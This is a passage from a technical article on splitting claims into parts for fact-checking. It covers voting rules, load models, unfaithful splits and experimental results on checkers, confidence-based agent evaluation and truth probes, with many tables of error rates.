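| At least 6 votes for the whole | 0.47 | 0.015 |

Choosing at random between requiring seven votes and requiring eight could match the 0.47 false-rejection rate in the last row, with a false-acceptance rate of about 0.010 instead of 0.015. Voting on each part is therefore better here at equal false rejection. Three judges have fewer vote requirements to choose from. If they voted on each part and chose at random between requiring two votes and requiring three, to match the 0.49 false-rejection rate for voting on the whole, they would accept 13% of claims with one false part, compared with 11% for voting on the whole.

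### The mirror case for "or"

For a disjunction, voting on each part accepts the claim if at least one part wins a majority, and voting on the whole accepts it if a majority of judges each accept at least one part. By De Morgan's laws, the earlier results for conjunctions apply with "true" and "false" swapped and "accept" and "reject" swapped. If both parts are false and three judges are each right 70% of the time, voting on each part correctly rejects the claim 61% of the time, and voting on the whole does so 49% of the time. If exactly one part is true, voting on each part wrongly rejects the claim 17% of the time, and voting on the whole does so 11% of the time.

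For "or" claims, voting on the whole claim is more lenient than voting on each part. If the members of a large committee are each right about each part less than 70.7% of the time, the committee will almost always accept a two-part disjunction when both parts are false. Most members will have wrongly accepted at least one part, even if few of them agree on which.

The verdict on a claim that mixes "and" with "or" can also depend on how finely the committee splits it. Bovens and Rabinowicz give the example of (A or B) and (C or D). A majority may reject each of A, B, C and D, while different majorities accept "A or B" and "C or D". The committee then rejects the whole claim if it votes on A, B, C and D separately, but accepts it if it votes on "A or B" and "C or D".

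### When the parts are easier to check

The committee members were equally accurate under both procedures. In practice, people often split a claim because they expect to judge the parts more accurately, but they also have less time for each one. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the conference-schedule example, model this for a person with a fixed budget of effort. The probability that the person carries out a check correctly is at least

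c = f(e) × exp(−ℓ/s).

Here e is the effort spent on the check, and f(e) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with effort. The load ℓ is how much the person has to read and keep in mind. The scale s grows with expertise, so an expert makes fewer mistakes under the same load.

A split review can lose in two ways, since every check has to succeed and each gets only a share of the effort. If the one-shot check has load L and the whole effort budget E, the guaranteed probability of carrying out every part check correctly is higher than that of carrying out the one-shot check correctly when

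L − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) > s × ln[f(E) / (f(e₁) × … × f(eₙ))].

The left side is the total load that splitting saves. When the checks share the effort equally, the right side is never negative, so making each check lighter is not enough if the total load stays the same or grows.

Zhang and colleagues apply the model to a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices. The reviewer can multiply the matrices directly, with an assumed load of 0.20, or run rounds of Freivalds' random check, with an assumed load of 0.010 to 0.014 per round. Both reviews have the same effort budget and computing tool. The aim is to guarantee at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance.

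| Review | False acceptance at most | True acceptance at least |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| Four Freivalds rounds | 0.065 | 0.929 |
| Five Freivalds rounds | 0.033 | 0.911 |

Only the five-round review meets both targets, but each round must be about 98.9% reliable, compared with 95% for the direct check. The requirement is higher because a true claim must pass all five rounds, and the model that supplies the intermediate results is also assumed to fail in 1% of rounds.

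Five rounds meet the false-acceptance target only partly by being stricter. Discarding 3% of the direct check's acceptances at random would lower its true acceptance to 0.911 but its false acceptance only to 0.060, still well above 0.033. Four rounds have slightly worse guarantees than direct multiplication for both true and false acceptance.

The result depends heavily on the assumed loads. With a load of 0.10 instead of 0.20, direct multiplication would have guarantees of 0.034 and 0.966, which meet both targets without splitting. Zhang and colleagues call the model illustrative and did not test it on people. The figures are worst-case guarantees, so a review with a weaker guarantee may still make fewer mistakes in practice.

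### Checks that expose only their own part

Splitting works unusually well in the matrix example because every round of Freivalds' check can detect an error anywhere in the matrix. Most split checks cover only one part of the claim, so checking the chemist's birthplace cannot reveal that the date of her doctorate is wrong.

If five checks could each expose any error and each missed it 10% of the time, independently, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if each check covers a different fact, only one of them examines the false fact, so the AND rule's usual limit of 0.10 applies. Splitting a conjunction therefore reduces false acceptance only if the check of each part is more accurate than the check of the whole.

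Under the load model, splitting a claim can work very well if the load divides neatly. Suppose a 20-fact biography has a load of 0.20, the same as the direct multiplication, each fact has a load of 0.01, and effort is no constraint, so f = 1. With s = 3.4, as in the matrix example, a reviewer does the one-shot check correctly 94.3% of the time and each part check correctly 99.7% of the time. The reviewer therefore gets all 20 parts right 94.3% of the time. If every mistake gives the wrong verdict, both reviews reject 5.7% of true biographies. But the one-shot check accepts 5.7% of false ones, while the split check accepts at most 0.3%. Each part's error rate is about one twentieth of the whole's, which is the break-even point for false rejection.

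Limited effort can eliminate this gain. Dividing the 120 units of effort from the matrix example among the 20 facts would leave 6 for each. With the values that Zhang and colleagues assume for f, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true biography would fall from 0.94 for the one-shot check to 0.38 for the split check, while the limit on false acceptance would improve only from 0.062 to 0.047. The split check would do even worse if the facts required the same background, because the reviewer would have to reread it for each one.

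### Splits that lose part of the claim

The calculations so far also assume a faithful split, meaning that the parts, under the combining rule, are true exactly when the original claim is true. A program might violate this assumption by splitting "she resigned because of the scandal" into "she resigned" and "there was a scandal". Both parts can be true even if she resigned because of illness, and even a perfect checker would then accept the false claim.

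*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires faithfulness. The method estimates whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, has succeeded. A language model splits "the task succeeded" into parts that should each be necessary and together be sufficient. For a programming task, these might be "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The model may also restate a part more specifically, for instance by replacing "the reported bug has been resolved" with "the repaired loop now processes every item exactly once". The two statements are equivalent only if the loop was the bug's sole cause.

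Unfaithful splits set a lower limit on false acceptance. Let u be the share of false claims for which every extracted part is true, and suppose that each claim has m parts. The checker accepts these claims whenever it correctly accepts all their parts, so with independent errors

false-acceptance rate ≥ u(1 − r)ᵐ.

A perfect part checker has r = 0, and its false-acceptance rate is exactly u. A checker with r above zero can have a limit below u, but only because it sometimes rejects true parts.

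Suppose that claims have two parts and that u, the share of false claims that are split unfaithfully, is 0.10. Both parts are true in these claims, while one part is false in the other 90% of false claims. The checker from the running example accepts the first group with probability 0.95² = 0.90 and the second with probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, so it accepts 17.6% of false claims overall. Perfect part checks would reduce this to 10%. A one-shot check that wrongly accepts 8% of false claims would still have a lower false-acceptance rate. Repeating the part checks or using a second checker wouldn't reduce the remaining 10%, because the verdicts on those parts are already correct.

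Adding the missing part, "the scandal caused her resignation", would complete the split, but this part implies the other two, so it is as hard to check as the original claim. If the checker in the running example judges the causal part alone, it accepts a true one with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.10. Adding the two easier parts multiplies both probabilities by 0.9025 when those parts are true, which again has the same effect as discarding acceptances at random. The split would help only if separating the causal question led the checker to examine it more carefully.

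Splitting a claim can help a checker distinguish between versions it would otherwise accept. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives two versions of a claim about a gene variant called APOE4. In both, APOE4 increases two processes in nerve cells, but in one version this delays the degeneration of certain neurons, while in the other it causes the degeneration. A checker that judged each version whole accepted both, although they contradict each other. When the last clause was a separate part, the checker accepted one version and rejected the other. Even this split may not be entirely faithful, because the original wording can mean that the two processes cause the degeneration, while the extracted part attributes it to APOE4 without specifying how.

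Models seem to have general difficulty with relationships between facts. Liu and colleagues built false claims in which the most prominent part was true and the error lay elsewhere, often in how several pieces of evidence fitted together. Giving eight models the relevant facts as isolated statements did not consistently help them reject these claims. Adding statements about how the facts were related did help, for texts, tables and charts. Splitting a claim into isolated facts leaves out this information about how they are related.

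*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the model identify the relationships in a sentence before splitting it, then using a separate checklist to test whether the parts express them. Splitting a text can also lose relationships that span many sentences. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test set, based on summaries of books and television series, in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is false. If a program extracts only those individual claims, u is 1, and even a perfect part checker accepts every false story.

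An unfaithful split can also make the checker reject true claims. From "she won the prize for her work on polymers", a program might extract "she won the prize alone". If she shared the prize, even a perfect checker will reject the original claim, though it is true. If this happens to a share v of true claims, the false-rejection rate is at least v(1 − a), since the false part passes with probability at most a. Leaving out a case of an "or" claim has the same effect. If a program splits "she won the prize in the 1960s" into the years 1960 to 1968 and she won in 1969, even a perfect checker will reject the claim.

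*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that ensures splitting a claim into small parts preserves its truth. It also notes that a split can preserve the literal truth and still lose what a reader would infer. "The scandal broke, and she resigned a week later" is true if both events happened in that order, and checking the parts of a faithful split will confirm it. But most readers will infer that she resigned because of the scandal, which none of the checks examined.

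## What experiments on splitting claims have found

Experiments have given mixed results on whether splitting a claim helps. In one early comparison, judging a text claim by claim made ChatGPT more accurate but GPT-4 less accurate. Hu and colleagues tried to explain such conflicts by varying the checker, the splitting method and the length of the text.

The researchers split texts using three sets of instructions. FActScore's are meant to produce single facts, VeriScore's keep only verifiable claims, and the third set comes from WiCE, a collection of Wikipedia claims. A search gathered evidence for each part, a checker scored the part, and the program accepted the text if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5. For comparison, the checker also judged each text as a whole.

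### A weak checker and a stronger one

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three splits slightly helped AlignScore, a weak checker, but all three hurt the stronger MiniCheck-7B. The error rates in the table follow from the recall and balanced accuracy that Hu and colleagues report. A checker that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Checker | Split | Average parts | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
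|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | None | 1 | 53% | 37% | 54.8% |
| AlignScore | VeriScore | 2.6 | 53% | 43% | 52.2% |
| AlignScore | WiCE | 3.1 | 55% | 33% | 56.3% |
| AlignScore | FActScore | 3.9 | 52% | 34% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck | None | 1 | 27% | 13% | 80.0% |
| MiniCheck | VeriScore | 2.6 | 35% | 15% | 74.7% |
| MiniCheck | WiCE | 3.1 | 34% | 12% | 76.8% |
| MiniCheck | FActScore | 3.9 | 47% | 11% | 71.1% |

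AlignScore's gains came mainly from accepting fewer unsupported claims, but with under 400 claims, a difference of two points could easily be chance. MiniCheck's losses came mainly from rejecting supported claims. The FActScore split made MiniCheck accept slightly fewer unsupported claims, but randomly discarding 27% of the claims it accepted without splitting would have worked better. That would give the same 47% false-rejection rate and a false-acceptance rate of 9% instead of 11%.

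On long texts, the same split made one checker much more lenient and another much stricter. Hu and colleagues used 396 Bing Chat answers, and FActScore's instructions split each one into 58 parts on average. An answer counted as unsupported if evidence refuted any claim in it.

| Checker | Supported answers rejected | Unsupported answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, whole answer | 77% | 19% |
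| MiniCheck, 58 parts | 13% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole answer | 16% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 58 parts | 83% | 18% |

After splitting, each checker accepted supported and unsupported answers at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were of almost no use. The harmonic mean may explain why the two checkers moved in opposite directions. If 57 of an answer's 58 parts score 1, the last part has to score below about 0.017 for the answer to fail. GPT-4o-mini's score is the probability it gives to the word "supported", and language models often put such probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The harmonic mean would then work much like the AND rule for GPT-4o-mini, while MiniCheck's more moderate scores would let errors through. MiniCheck was also very strict with whole answers, probably because a single search result had to support the whole answer.

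A shift from one type of error to the other can look like a large improvement. On 184 ChatGPT answers from the FELM collection, the WiCE split raised MiniCheck's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 48 to 68. The checker had mostly become more lenient. Its false-rejection rate fell from 62% to 21%, but its false-acceptance rate rose from 25% to 61%, and its balanced accuracy rose by only two points. A shift can also leave balanced accuracy unchanged. On political claims, FActScore's split left GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy at 58%, while its false-rejection rate rose from 35% to 65% and its false-acceptance rate fell from 49% to 19%.

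### Accuracy against noise

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but splitting and repeated searching introduce errors. Let acc(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, where the whole text has complexity k₀ and the average part has complexity k₁. Let t be the error from one search, T the accumulated error from all the searches, and s the error from splitting. Their formulas for accuracy are then

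whole: acc(k₀)(1 − t)

split: acc(k₁)(1 − s)(1 − T).

Splitting helps if the second value is larger. A strong checker already does well on the whole text, so it benefits less from shorter claims, and splitting is more likely to make it perform worse overall.

The formula uses the checker's accuracy on one average part, but a true conjunction passes the AND rule only if the checker accepts every part. Suppose the checker is right about 80% of whole claims and 95% of parts, t is 0.05, and splitting and searching together leave 90% of cases undamaged. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 for the whole claim and 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86 for the split, so splitting appears to help. But a true claim with four parts passes with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.90 = 0.73, so splitting makes false rejection more likely. The checker can reject a false claim by catching just one false part, so a single accuracy cannot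 describe both true and false claims.

Hu and colleagues did not measure s and T separately, so some of the loss they attribute to noise may be the checker's errors adding up. By the break-even condition for the AND rule, splitting the Wikipedia claims into four parts would keep MiniCheck's false-rejection rate at 27% only if the rate for each part were below about 7.6%. A rate of 15% per part would produce the observed 47% even with flawless splits and searches. These figures are only a guide, because the harmonic mean is not quite the AND rule.

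To vary complexity directly, Hu and colleagues joined one to nine sentences from the Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of parts. The table shows F1 scores for 3,000 such texts.

| Sentences in the text | F1 unsplit | Best F1 | Parts at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 4 |
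| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3 or 4 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 3 or 9 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 |

The best number of parts rises steadily with text length up to four sentences, then varies irregularly, although some splitting always works better than none. Scores for texts of different lengths are hard to compare because longer texts are more often unsupported, which alone can lower F1.

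A second test lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on the unsplit texts fell from 80% to 56%. Splitting no longer lowered accuracy, but it raised it by at most one point. The longer texts kept the labels of the original claims even though an added sentence may have been unsupported, so some of the answers counted as mistakes may have been correct.

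### Four kinds of faulty split

Hu and colleagues also read cases in which the checker was right about the whole text but wrong after it was split, and grouped the faults into four types.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | A sentence blames cancelled visas on a politician's remarks, but the parts mention only the cancellations and deportations. |
| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" does not identify the bacterium. |
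| Over-decomposition | A text about a fighter aircraft yields the part "I am an AI language model." |
| Altered meaning | A false claim that two men founded the World Bank becomes a statement that they did not. |

These faults affect different error rates. An omission can remove the false part of a false claim and leave only true ones, so omissions tend to raise the false acceptance rate, as in the unfaithful splits of the previous section. An ambiguous part may lead the search to the wrong evidence and cause a false rejection. Superfluous parts give the checker more chances to reject a true claim. A change of meaning can cause either error, and in the World Bank example a perfect checker would accept the false claim.

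GPT-4o then classified the faults in a larger set of splits. FActScore's instructions mostly produced too many parts, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. In a sample of 100, human judgements agreed with GPT-4o's 83% of the time.

Correcting the faults helped most where the original split had reduced accuracy the most. When GPT-4o-mini checked the FELM answers, FActScore's split lowered its balanced accuracy from 65% to 58%, and a model's revision of the split raised it to 67%. With VeriScore's split, balanced accuracy was 67% before revision and 68% after. The revision instructions also allowed the model to leave a text unsplit, so some of the recovery may have come from splitting less.

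### Evidence and verdicts for each part

A checker also needs the right evidence for each part. For *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues collected 399 claims from tweets about five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 parts. Three annotators divided most of the parts among themselves, judged them true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their judgement.

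The language model Qwen3-14B then read the parts, the evidence and any verdicts on the parts together, and classified each whole claim as true or false. No fixed rule, such as the AND rule, combined the verdicts. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
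| Parts, correct verdicts, all evidence repeated for each part | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Parts, correct verdicts, separate evidence for each part | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Parts, no verdicts, all evidence repeated | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Parts, no verdicts, separate evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Parts, Qwen's own verdicts, separate evidence | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| Parts, Qwen's own verdicts, all evidence repeated | 0.434 | 0.441 |

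Only the third row is a statistically significant improvement on the first, and it depends on humans choosing the evidence and giving the model the correct verdict on every part, help that a real checker would not have. Without those verdicts, separate evidence gave a lower macro-F1 than the unsplit claim. The figures don't include the two error rates, so we can't tell whether the gain came from fewer false acceptances or fewer false rejections.

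The model did poorly even with correct verdicts on every part. The AND rule would have made no mistakes if the splits were faithful and every part had a clear verdict. But annotators marked about a third of the parts unverified, which may partly explain the poor results. The labels for the whole claims and the parts may also sometimes conflict, because the whole claims kept their labels from an older dataset, while annotators judged the parts from articles published within two days of each event.

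Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence without verdicts on two other collections. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from many fields, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on 163 claims about COVID-19. The second drop could be chance. The model gave only one verdict per claim in these tests, so they measure the effect of a longer and more repetitive prompt, not the effect of separate checks.

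The worst results came from combining fallible verdicts with repeated evidence. With Qwen's verdicts, balanced accuracy was 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.63 for repeated evidence alone. Wrong verdicts on the parts were therefore worse than no verdicts, at least in this small test set of 240 parts.

A second labeller, a graph neural network that links tweets with news articles, marked 35% of the parts unverified and 5% false, compared with 16% and 24% for Qwen. Most of the "false" labels from each labeller were mistakes, which affected about 18% of all parts with Qwen and about 5% with the network. If these mistakes are independent, a three-part claim has at least one part wrongly labelled false 44% of the time with Qwen and 13% with the network.

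Abstaining can do less harm because one part marked false is enough to refute a conjunction, while a part marked unverified leaves it undecided, so whoever combines the verdicts can still check the evidence. But abstaining also misses more errors. The network found only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for Qwen.

However, the evidence that abstaining helped is weak. With separate evidence, the network's verdicts gave a macro-F1 of 0.584, though its result varied widely between runs, and Qwen's gave 0.596. With repeated evidence, the network's gave 0.442 and Qwen's gave 0.434. The cautious network did about as well as Qwen even though its verdicts on single parts were less accurate overall. This is consistent with abstaining being safer, but two labellers are too few to establish it.

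### Fitting the split to the checker

A program might learn how finely to split claims for each checker if checkers differ in how much they can judge at once. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measured the size of a part by its "atomicity", the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains, so a part with one fact has atomicity 0 and a part with four has atomicity 2. With retrieved evidence, one checker was most confident about single facts, another about pairs and a third about groups of four.

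A small program was trained to decide repeatedly whether to split a part of a claim in two. Its reward was the rise in the checker's confidence, defined as the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false". Confidence can be measured without correct answers for the new parts, and it had tracked accuracy closely in earlier tests. The verdicts on the parts were combined using the AND rule.

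On claims with two or four facts from PerplexityAI's biographies, the trained program was on average 0.12 more accurate than fixed ways of splitting. On claims from ChatGPT's biographies, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, accuracy was 0.64 with the trained program, compared with an average of about 0.83 with the fixed splits. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ChatGPT claims being too hard for the checker.

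A change in strictness would also explain it. Several fixed splits scored exactly 0.835 on the four-fact ChatGPT claims, as they would if the checker rejected every claim and 83.5% of the claims were false. Several also scored 0.392 on the four-fact PerplexityAI claims, which by the same reasoning would mean that most of those claims were true. Splitting less finely makes the AND rule more lenient, which raises accuracy where most claims are true and lowers it where most are false, even if the checker is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

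Later results with the same method support this reading. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports that the method produced only 1.7 parts per text on average. On the Bing Chat answers, it rejected 6% of the supported ones but accepted 92% of the unsupported ones.

The 2026 paper trains the splitter itself, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model first learns to imitate splits written by a much larger one. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct verdicts from MiniCheck, for meeting a checklist for good splitting, and for using the right format. The AND rule combines verdicts on short claims, and the harmonic mean combines them for long answers.

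| Way of splitting | Average parts | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| Lu and colleagues' method | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| New instructions, untrained model | 7.8 | 68.5% |
| New instructions, trained model | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Splitting claims into too many parts lowered accuracy under the AND rule. With FActScore's instructions, ChatGPT claims built from four facts were split into nearly 18 parts on average, and balanced accuracy was 62%. The trained model produced about four parts and reached 82%.

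Training on the checker's verdicts alone worked poorly. When rewarded only for format and correct verdicts, the model split claims into fewer, larger parts. It did better on text like its training data but worse on the FELM answers. With a checker not used in training, the full method beat an untrained model on four of six tests.

The comparison tested only ways of splitting claims and did not run MiniCheck on whole claims. Hu and colleagues' results provide a rough baseline for the two collections of long answers. On FELM, the trained splitter reached 56.4%, against 56.8% for MiniCheck without splitting. On the Bing Chat answers, the trained splitter reached 55.5%, against 52.2% for MiniCheck without splitting. Because the searches were not identical, these differences are too small to show that even a trained splitter beats checking claims whole on such texts.

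### Multiplying the confidence in each part

King and colleagues' Confidence Reasoning Graphs apply the logic of conjunction to probabilities instead of verdicts. A language model splits the claim that an AI agent completed its task into parts and attaches evidence to them from the record of the agent's work. A separate call estimates the probability of each part, and the program multiplies these probabilities. The method needs only one run of the agent and no training data.

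They tested it on 2,094 runs of agents doing software, office and other long tasks. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, averaged over ten groups of runs with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell gives the result from asking the model directly, then the result from the graph.

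| Model estimating confidence | Tasks | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8 27B | Software | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.66 → 0.57 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | Office | 0.49 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.62 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | Other long tasks | 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Software | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.57 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Office | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Other long tasks | 0.46 → 0.22 | 0.54 → 0.65 |

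The probabilities became much more realistic in most cases. With Qwen, the graphs were no better overall at separating good runs from bad ones. GPT-5.6 Sol improved at this, but it started close to guessing.

Multiplication can improve calibration without adding information about any particular run. Models asked directly for a probability are usually overconfident, and multiplying several numbers below 1 lowers the estimate. In one office task, the main steps had probabilities of 0.93 to 0.96, but the estimate for the whole task was 0.58. Multiplication can also lower the estimate too much. GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs gave the office runs an average confidence of 0.15, although 39% succeeded.

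King and colleagues' comparison of combining rules supports this explanation. They applied different rules to the same probabilities on one set of 192 office runs.

| Rule | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Lower Boole–Fréchet limit | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The product was the best calibrated, but the average and the minimum ranked the runs slightly better. With labelled examples, a simple rescaling of the direct answers also removed much of the overconfidence, lowering the calibration error on the office tasks from 0.49 to 0.16. The same rescaling lowered the graphs' error to 0.07, so the graphs were still better calibrated than the direct answers.

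The better-calibrated graphs were not more faithful. Three language models judged whether each part in a sample of graphs was necessary for the claim above it. For the office tasks, they judged 42–64% of the parts necessary in Qwen's graphs and 65–80% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Yet Qwen's calibration error was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An unnecessary part can only lower the product of the parts' probabilities, and this may accidentally offset overconfidence.

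A single bad estimate can also distort the product, just as a single false rejection makes the AND rule reject the whole claim. In one run, an agent entered an invalid status, corrected it and completed the task. The graph recorded the error but not the correction, so one part received a probability of 0.10 and the whole task 0.08. A user could at least trace the low figure to that part and overrule it.

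### Truth probes on whole compound statements

A truth probe can judge "A and B" in one step, from a language model's internal state after the model has read the whole sentence. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, all four kinds of probe trained on simple statements beat chance on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. They did worse on disjunctions in three of the six topics: classes of animals, symbols of chemical elements, and Spanish–English translations.

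The paper suggests that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret. By De Morgan's laws, a checker that recognises true and false parts equally well would do equally well on "and" and "or", given matching mixes of true and false parts. The difference could therefore come from the model's handling of "or", unequal error rates on true and false parts, or the mix of statements in the tests.

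Success on compound statements also may not carry over to other models or logical forms. The same paper found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in the older Llama-2-7B, but worked on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on conjunctions of two facts about cities, and the probes were almost perfect from the early to middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, probes could read truth only in later layers. That statement, written out in full, is an "or" of ten "and" claims, one for each pair of cities.

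Neither study's main tests compare a probe on the whole statement with probes on the parts and a combining rule. The comparison can't be made from the published scores either, because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks statements and doesn't give r and a at a particular cut-off. If a probe had the running example's error rates on single facts and its errors were independent, the AND rule would reject 9.75% of true two-part conjunctions and accept 9.5% of those with one false part. For two-part disjunctions, the OR rule would accept 19% of those with no true part and reject 4.5% of those with one true part. A probe on the whole statement would need lower error rates than these to be more accurate.
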